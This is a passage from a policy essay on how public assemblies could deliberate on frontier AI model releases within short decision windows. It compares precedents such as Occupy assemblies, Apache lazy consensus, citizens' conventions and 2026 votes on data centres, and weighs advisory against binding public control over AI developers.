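Reaching agreement in working groups took about 80 percent of the time in Huitema's sample. These groups design complicated technology and have no release date to meet, so the total time is weak evidence of how fast they could answer a single question.

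After the engineers had agreed on everything, editing and publication took roughly another three months. The authors' last check of the text is supposed to take two days, but it took more than a month on average. Some authors explained to Huitema that they lived in different time zones, disputed the editors' changes or had more urgent things to do. So approving the wording of a finished agreement can take longer than the 30 days that American officials may get with a new model.

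### A 30-day window, day by day

Suppose that on a Monday a developer opens a 30-day window for public input and announces it the same day. Organisers already have money, staff and a hall. A citizens' assembly and a general assembly with a fallback vote each try to recommend who should get access to the model.

| Days | General assembly | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A working group drafts the question and requests documents | Organisers draft the question and post invitations |
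| 4–5 | The question stays online for 48 hours | People reply |
| 6–14 | The working group reads the documents and questions experts | People reply |
| 15–17 | The group briefs the public on three evenings | Organisers draw the members and confirm their places |
| 18–19 | Small groups meet and send in their points | Organisers replace dropouts and send out a briefing paper |
| 20–21 | A full meeting hears concerns and amendments | On the first weekend, members learn the basics and write questions |
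| 22–24 | The working group redrafts the proposal | Members go back to work while experts prepare answers |
| 25–26 | The new text stays online for 48 hours | Experts finish their answers |
| 27–28 | The assembly decides, with the second day in reserve | On the second weekend, members hear the answers, draft and vote |
| 29–30 | Organisers publish the result and the developer responds | Organisers publish the result and the developer responds |

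Both schedules only just fit. The citizens' assembly spends 19 days recruiting and preparing its members, who then meet for four full days, about the least that such a body normally gets. The experts have five days to prepare answers that would take a Danish panel's experts some weeks. The general assembly doesn't need to recruit, so it can use that time to study and redraft. Its weakness is that people can turn up on day 27 having missed everything else. If someone blocks the proposal that day, the assembly has one more day to find a solution before it must vote.

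Late documents would disrupt both plans, and the system card may still be a draft on day 3. The developer also has at most two days to act on the result, which is enough time to restrict access or postpone the launch but hardly enough to build and test a new safeguard. Both plans also depend on the developer announcing day 1.

The Global Assembly on food and climate is a more realistic guide to the pace of a worldwide body. Based on dates from Democracy Without Borders, its 14 sessions took 56 days, or about one every four days. Meeting every second day would have shortened this to four weeks, but would have been much harder for people with jobs and families. But the organisers had begun by drawing locations the previous September, so the whole process took about six months.

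The length of the window therefore matters. With the 14 days that some industry officials wanted, the citizens' assembly would still be collecting replies when the model came out. With the 90 days in an earlier draft of the order, both assemblies could finish with time to spare, and a global one could hold its sessions if somebody had already selected the members. A delegate structure for a million people would need nearly all of the 30 days just for its meetings. Even if every schedule held, a company that launched a model every two weeks, as Google did that autumn, would usually have two windows open at once.

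### Notice and emergencies

Occupy Wall Street's 48-hour rule was meant to let people prepare their responses and choose which evenings to attend, according to the chapter in Nonprofit Quarterly. In the example, the rule takes up only four of the general assembly's 30 days. Two days' notice is enough for a company to email its staff but may not be enough for a nurse to swap a shift, so longer notice would be fairer where the window allows it.

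The assembly could also consider emergency proposals that nobody had circulated in advance. This saves two days but removes the chance to prepare, which mattered little for small purchases such as mops. With a frontier model, the people most likely to arrive prepared at short notice are those who already knew about the release, including the developer's employees.

The emergency procedure could also become the normal one. If a developer always announces its plans late, every release will count as an emergency. One remedy would be to make emergency decisions expire after about a week unless a meeting called with proper notice confirms them. The assembly could then recommend a temporary hold quickly, without letting the people who attended one evening settle the matter.

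### Approval by silence

Software projects have a faster method called "lazy consensus". The Apache Software Foundation is a nonprofit that supports many open-source projects, whose contributors work from different countries and rarely meet. A contributor announces a plan on the project's mailing list and goes ahead if nobody objects within a set time, which the foundation says is usually 72 hours. Apache Airavata's *Lazy Consensus* explains that three days allow for time zones and people's other commitments. The foundation also gives no weight to a veto without a justification.

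Treating silence as consent works well for a small correction to a program, because the people on the mailing list know the code and somebody can usually undo a mistake. But the Apache Software Foundation's *How Apache projects use consensus* requires a vote for any "important, binding, hard-to-reverse decision", and gives declaring a release as its example. This precedent counts against using silence to approve frontier models.

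Silence is also much harder to interpret when most people never see the notice. Suppose 5,000 people subscribe to an assembly's announcements, and 2 percent of them, or 100 people, would object to a particular release. If only one in 100 subscribers reads the notice in time, the expected number of objections is one, and there is about a 37 percent chance that nobody objects. In that case, the developer could announce that no one had opposed the release.

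An assembly could still use the method for its own routine business, such as correcting the briefing guide. It might also help with minor model updates that stay within limits the assembly has already set. A developer would announce the update, and a single reasoned objection within 72 hours would send the update to a full meeting. Somebody would have to reject frivolous objections, since a competitor could otherwise delay every update by emailing an objection.

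### Keeping an assembly ready

A standing assembly saves time by keeping its members, staff and basic training in place between decisions. In the 30-day example, a standing citizens' assembly could skip recruitment, meet on the first weekend and vote on the second. It would finish on day 14, just within the shortest window that anyone in industry proposed.

If a decision came up every two weeks and each one took two weekends, the members would never have a weekend off. If six panels of 50 people took turns, each member would give up two weekends in every twelve. That seems possible with good pay, but it requires 300 trained members, and people caring for children or relatives would probably still drop out first.

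Permanence also weakens one of the main advantages of a lottery, which is that nobody can lobby the members before they are drawn. A developer could spend a year getting to know the members of a standing assembly, and the members may come to think like the experts they hear from every month. The permanent system in the German-speaking region of Belgium avoids some of this. A standing council of 24 citizens chooses the subjects and follows up on the results, while separate, newly drawn assemblies deliberate. Using this system for AI would protect the members' independence but bring back most of the recruitment time.

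A general assembly can become a standing body by meeting every week. It then has a place, a procedure and some experienced facilitators when a release comes up, though it can't keep the same people attending. Even a stable membership doesn't guarantee a quick decision. The residents of Christiania had known one another and the dispute for years, and they still let several deadlines pass because they disagreed about the answer.

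### Limits agreed in advance

An assembly saves the most time by agreeing on a rule before there is a deadline. Suppose that, over three months when no model is awaiting release, it agrees that only approved defenders may use a model that testers disagree about. In September a developer opens a 30-day window for a decision, and on day 20 the testers report that they disagree. An official applies the rule on day 21 and publishes the reasons. The assembly later reviews whether the official applied it properly.

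In 1994, the Zapatista villages voted on a peace offer and then on what to do if they rejected it. About 97 percent chose continued resistance and a new national dialogue, and about 3 percent chose to resume fighting. The leadership could therefore announce the rejection, a ceasefire and its next steps in one communiqué, without consulting the villages again.

The assembly gives up any say over the particular model and must trust officials to read its rule as it meant it. Christiania's experience is a warning. The residents gave their negotiators a short written mandate which said, among other things, that Christiania must keep its consensus-based self-government and be able to choose who lived there. Starecheski found that the state agency's list of Christiania's aims omitted both points and added others, such as legalising the area and preparing for new buildings. If two parties could describe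 a short list so differently while negotiating over it, an official would have even more room for interpretation when applying a rule to a kind of model the assembly had never imagined.

The assembly's limits will probably last longer if they refer to deaths, stolen records or who may have access rather than to a score on a particular test. The assembly could also have its rules expire after a year, so that officials could not put off a review until people had lost interest. Neither measure would help the users of a badly judged release in the meantime, but they would at least know which rule the official had claimed to follow.

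### Landemore's three tiers

In her August 2026 essay, Landemore proposed a different way to save time, by starting with the fastest form of consultation and replacing its results as those from slower forms come in. She would prefer a global process held in person over several years, but she doubts there is time for it.

In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do for them and what it should never be allowed to do. Models would combine the answers into an interim draft "within months", with separate results for each region so that disagreements stay visible. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft together online in real time, helped by AI facilitators. Participants could correct the reasons the models had given and replace recommendations they disliked. In the third tier, countries would hold citizens' assemblies and,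 where possible, referendums, and a final global assembly could approve, amend or replace the earlier texts.

Landemore has some evidence that the first tier can be quick. In 2025 Anthropic's AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. Her example of the second tier is a 2022 forum in which Meta had nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries meet in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. The forum shows that online deliberation can be large, but not that it can be organised quickly.

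Even the first tier is too slow for a decision about one model. If the companies had begun on the day the essay appeared and taken three months, they would have finished the draft in early November, after OpenAI had released one Astra model and shelved the next. A chatbot survey about a single release might fit into 30 days, given how fast Anthropic collected its interviews. But the survey would reveal a launch the company may want to keep confidential, and the company would be using its own product to ask its own customers whether to launch the model.

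Landemore, however, wants a constitution for AI rather than verdicts on individual models. She compares its force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners invoke. Her plan is therefore best understood as a way to set limits in advance. For that purpose, the first tier's weakness is vagueness more than slowness. Most of humanity might endorse "AI must never help anyone attack a hospital", but every developer would reply that its model already complies. A rule that an official could apply on day 21 has to cover disputed tests and exceptions, which people could not debate before the second tier.

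The fastest tier depends most on the companies. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared the apparent values of 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any society. She suggests having several models debate the draft to leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned, but acknowledges that a few laboratories would still control the models. Micah Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI. If he is right, public bodies would have little chance of supervising a worldwide consultation organized in a few months.

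Landemore expects the slower tiers to take over before the first draft "hardens into something unexamined". That is optimistic if developers start using the draft at once. Assemblies and referendums in many countries would take years, and companies would release dozens of models in the meantime. If a later assembly rejected part of the draft, a developer could tighten the safeguards on a model it still ran on its own servers, but it could not take back weights it had published. Companies could reduce this risk by agreeing to use the draft to justify only releases they can reverse.

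## Getting the result acted on

A company could also break such a promise, and an assembly would have little power to stop it. The assemblies of 2011 seldom had this problem because the people who made a decision could usually carry it out themselves. The people in Zuccotti Park agreed to buy mops, bought them and cleaned the park. Occupy Oakland could not make the whole city strike, but those who had voted for the strike could at least stay away from work.

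People who recommend holding back a frontier model can't take comparable action the next morning. They can stop using the developer's products, but if 1,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users left, OpenAI would lose about one user in 900,000. A few hundred of the company's engineers could do more by refusing to work on the launch. For everyone else, the result matters only if a company or government acts on it.

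Developers say they want some form of public control. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, notes that OpenAI has called for key decisions about AI to go through democratic processes. But Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, describes a handful of executives and officials settling matters in private. At the end of September 2026, the leading companies signed a voluntary White House accord to regulate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a joint body to coordinate testing before release. The companies fund it themselves, and no regulator backs it.

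### From advice to a veto

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, distinguish six levels of public control over a decision, inspired by the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI may persuade people. Applied to the release of a model, the levels look like this:

| Level | What the public process does | Example for a release |
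|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The developer decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | An assembly says who should have access, and the developer interprets the answer as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The assembly's access rule takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Binds the developer | The rule takes effect unless it proves technically or legally impossible |
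| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding assembly meets whenever a model crosses an agreed threshold |
| L5 | Governs itself | Public bodies also decide when assemblies meet and how they work |

A company could use different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that it might put releases at L2 and the rules for a model's behaviour at L4. It could also bind itself for a limited time, such as two years.

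The step from L1 to L2 makes the largest practical difference. If a developer ignores advice at L1, nothing happens, but at L2 the assembly's rule takes effect unless the developer acts. As with a deadlocked assembly, whoever benefits from the default can just wait.

A duty to reply belongs at L1, because the developer may still refuse, but it is considerably stronger than ordinary advice. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, parliament has to debate the recommendations of the region's permanent citizens' assemblies and give reasons for any it rejects. A developer could accept the same duty without handing over any decision.

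Meta has given up more control than this. Its Oversight Board is a panel of appointed experts and does not represent the public. The board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at L4, but it can only advise on wider policy. An AI developer might similarly let an outside panel hear a small hospital's appeal for access to a restricted model, while still deciding by itself whether to release the model at all.

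### What developers did with public input

| Exercise | Question | Who took part | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | What rules should a chatbot follow? | About 1,000 American adults | A research model, and one clause used to train a released model |
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | How could the public give input on AI? | 10 teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants | The teams built prototypes |
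| OpenAI survey, 2025 | Which of four answers to a prompt is best? | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries | Some of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour |
| Meta forums, 2022 to 2024 | How should Meta deal with harassment in virtual reality and, later, how should chatbots behave? | Nearly 6,500 people, then more than 1,000 in each of two later forums | The results informed Meta's policy and product teams |
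| Anthropic interviews, 2025 | How do you use AI, and what do you hope to use it for? | Nearly 81,000 Claude users | No known change to a model or policy |

None of these exercises asked the public whether, when or to whom a company should release a model.

In the 2023 exercise described in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, sought a sample that matched American adults by age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because others had submitted confused statements in pilot runs. Participants added 1,127 statements on Polis and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person.

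The Collective Intelligence Project's moderators cut the statements to 275. The organisers kept those that both opinion groups supported, merged similar ones and rewrote them in the form needed for training. About half the ideas overlapped with the rules Anthropic's staff had written. Researchers then trained one small model on each set of rules. People found the two models equally helpful and harmless, and the model trained on the public's rules was slightly less biased on all nine social dimensions the researchers tested.

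Landemore reasonably treats this as evidence that public input can improve a model, though the effect was small. The exercise also shows that a company can adopt the public's rules in writing and still give the model little training in applying some of them. Anthropic trained both models on the same prompts, and later concluded that this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's rules may not have applied to those prompts.

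The moderators removed one statement that came close to a release question, which proposed keeping AI from people with a criminal record and limiting illegal uses. They had reasons to reject it, since they wanted rules about values and not about the product. Still, a participant had tried to say who should have access, and the exercise had no way to include that view.

OpenAI's survey concerned its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants did not read the document. They ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of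 pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences.

Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly with the help of another AI model. Staff then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or as infeasible. One concern was whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation, which a survey of reactions to single prompts could hardly have settled. But OpenAI also stated that it was less likely to adopt a change the higher the rule stood in its hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules. The company did not check with the participants that the proposals matched what they had meant.

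The other exercises produced fewer lasting results. Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its 2023 grants, writes in her August essay that the programme fell far short of what the company's reach could support. She thinks more highly of Meta's forums. The two on generative AI covered matters such as how transparent chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Ovadya and colleagues rate them L1.

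Anthropic's interviews, held in 70 languages, reached by far the most people, but participants did not talk to one another. The company published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, soon after the interviews. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a few outside experts, and the public did not take part. The drafters may have learned something from the interviews, but users had no draft to comment on.

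### What became of the French convention's proposals

Governments have made firmer promises than these companies, with mixed results. President Macron said in 2019 that the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. The convention's 150 members delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron accepted 146 and rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends.

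Ministers and parliament weakened many of the proposals that President Macron had accepted from France's Citizens' Convention for Climate. The members wanted to phase out domestic flights on routes where a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. The government also dropped a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution after the two houses of parliament failed to agree on the wording. In February 2021 the members met again and rated the government's treatment of their work at an average of 3.3 out of 10.

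Counting accepted proposals would give the government a score of 98 percent. The members' score may be too harsh, since they were judging what happened to their own work, and parts of it did become law. Macron also had a point when he complained that being written by 150 citizens did not make a text scripture. An elected parliament may change a proposal, but that is not what Macron had promised.

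Ireland's assembly was promised less but had more effect, in its case on abortion law. In 2017 its members recommended that parliament should be free to liberalise the law. A committee of politicians from all parties studied their report, and in May 2018 voters removed the constitutional ban by 66 percent to 34. The assembly's recommendations were not binding, but the referendum was. It would be hard to hold a referendum on every new model, but possible to hold one on a general limit.

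### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters used binding power over the AI industry's data centres, though not its models. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data centre construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77 percent of voters overall opposed data centre development. Most measures were legally binding, but Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) also lists advisory questions.

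Residents proposed more than half of the measures through citizen initiatives, but by election day a voter could only accept or reject the text. Someone who would have welcomed a small data centre that paid for its own power lines had no way to propose one.

A town meeting has more room for such ideas, and at least one dealt with data centres in 2026. In January a resident of Royalton, Vermont, took her worries about large data centres to the selectboard, the town's elected executive. One member agreed with her but doubted that voters "have been properly informed", according to Valley News. The chairman answered that they would learn about it through the process. The board put a moratorium on the town meeting agenda and planned an information session for 24 February. Valley News (2026) reported that the town meeting approved the moratorium from the floor on 3 March.

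A meeting can debate a more complicated text, as one did in Southborough, Massachusetts. *Town Meeting debates line between balanced and exclusionary Industrial Park zoning* describes the debate there over planning rules, which included data centres, and an amendment to those rules. The planners had proposed at least doubling the required gap between new projects and residential or conservation land. Residents could argue about how far away a building should be, which a yes-or-no ballot on a ban does not allow.

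Dario (2026), in *In New England, towns are using a very old approach*, reports that towns across New England were using local powers to slow or stop data centres. Other towns decided by ballot. Nottingham, New Hampshire, adopted a 12-month moratorium in September by 1,335 votes to 143, according to WSHU's *Nottingham voters overwhelmingly approve moratorium on data centers* (2026). Eight towns in Maine approved bans in November, according to O'Connor (2026) in *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*. North Berwick's ban was permanent. Officials there had skipped a moratorium because they thought a vote on an ordinance could bring in a ban sooner, according to Oss (2026) in *Why North Berwick plans to skip a data center moratorium*.

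These votes had an effect because towns control land use. No town has similar control over a model that a company trains in another state and sells online, and a developer turned away by one town can look for land in the next. A town can also lift a moratorium, so it risks much less by deciding quickly than a developer does by publishing a model's weights. The New England votes are good evidence that local people will turn out when a decision is theirs, but not much evidence about whether they would turn out to advise OpenAI.

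### Should the result bind the developer?

Ovadya and colleagues think the case for handing over a decision is strongest when it affects third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the process. The release of a frontier model usually meets all three conditions. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release.

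If an assembly's decision isn't binding, a developer can ignore it and still cite the meeting as a sign of public support. The developer also chooses the question, as every company in the table did. Someone who rearranges work to attend and then hears nothing is unlikely to come again. Ovadya and colleagues add that sharing power may harm a company less than regulation, a forced break-up or the loss of public trust. This argument will persuade a company that fears those outcomes, but probably not one that expects the government to leave it alone.

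Accountability is the most obvious difficulty with a binding veto. Voters can remove a legislator and shareholders can replace a director, but nobody can dismiss several hundred people who attended a meeting. Ovadya and colleagues argue against leaving the matter to regulation by elected governments, because developers are closer to the facts and can move faster, and because AI crosses borders. These are good reasons for companies to consult people without waiting for a law, but weaker reasons for letting an open meeting overrule those companies.

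Liability is a related problem. Suppose an assembly approves a release and someone uses the model to shut down a hospital. The hospital would sue the developer, which would blame the assembly, whose members could not pay. A developer could avoid this by accepting a veto that lets the assembly delay or narrow a release but not force one. The assembly's approval would not excuse the developer from anything. A mistaken delay would harm hospitals that needed the model for defence, so the veto should expire after a fixed time.

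Binding power also increases the incentive to capture the assembly. Suppose a company would gain $100 million from a month's delay to a rival's model. Packing the assembly would be worth up to $10 million to the company if the rival follows one recommendation in ten, and up to $100 million if the result is binding. The members would also be deciding without the redacted evidence. An advisory assembly can recommend holding the model unless the secret tests are reassuring. If an assembly with the final say set that condition, someone else would have to judge whether it had been met.

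Government pressure might also lead a company to break its promise to obey an assembly. Austin reports that in September President Trump threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory power against AI companies that tried to slow development. A developer that delayed a model at an assembly's request might have to justify the delay to him. If several developers agreed to follow the same assembly, they could also face antitrust questions.

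Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company can bind itself to a badly made decision if it hands over power before the process is good enough. They would check, among other things, whether the people deciding are representative and informed, and whether the process can withstand manipulation. An open assembly does poorly on representativeness and resistance to manipulation. Proposals that give the public more power therefore tend to use selected members. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* suggests a representative council of 100 people, who would train for three months, serve for two years and choose three constitutions for AI. They would choose from texts written by AI companies and others, and could not draft their own.

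For an open assembly, requiring the developer to reply within a fixed time looks like the best compromise. It gives a competitor little reason to pack the assembly with supporters, and the developer can still refuse advice that its secret test results contradict. The companies' new standards authority would be a sensible place for one of the "docking points" that Davies proposes, because a rule adopted there would apply to three leading developers at once, so none would put itself at a disadvantage to the others by following it. But the companies pay for the authority, so they could close the docking point whenever they disliked the advice it received.

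### Signs that an assembly had influence

Developers can easily exaggerate what a consultation changed. Suppose an assembly makes 20 recommendations and the developer adopts 17, including 16 it had already planned. The developer can report 85 percent adoption, but it adopted only one of the four recommendations on which the two sides disagreed, or 25 percent. Similarly, OpenAI's 80 percent agreement shows how close the public already was to the Model Spec, and only the remaining fifth could have changed it.

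An observer could look for these signs:

- The developer published its release plan before the assembly met, and the final plan differs from it in the direction that the assembly asked for.
- A named person at the company had the job of replying by a set date, and answered each recommendation separately, with reasons for every refusal.
- The change cost the developer something, such as a later launch, fewer customers or extra engineering work. A company that agrees only to cheap requests may have been going to grant them anyway.
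- The system card or the access rules contain a specific provision that readers can trace to the assembly's text.
- Outside testers confirm that the provision works. If the assembly asked for small hospitals to have access, some small hospitals should actually have it.
- The participants, when somebody asks them afterwards, recognise the provision as what they meant.
- The developer applies it to the next model too, or explains publicly why it has not.

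The first sign is the most useful, but developers are least likely to provide it because publishing a plan would show competitors what is coming. A company could instead give a sealed copy of the plan to an outside evaluator, who would open it after the launch and report what had changed.

Anthropic's 2023 exercise does fairly well by this standard. The company published the public's rules next to its own, listed its judgement calls and released the data, so anyone could see where the two sets of rules differed. But the exercise required little of the company and had little lasting effect, since most of the public's rules went only into a research model and the public had no part in writing the 2026 constitution.

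These signs would miss some influence. In Nottingham, the developer withdrew its proposal after a public backlash, months before the town voted. Likewise, a company that expects an assembly to object may narrow a release before the assembly meets, leaving no recommendation to trace. Internal records might show the reason, but outsiders would normally need the company's permission, or a subpoena, to read them.
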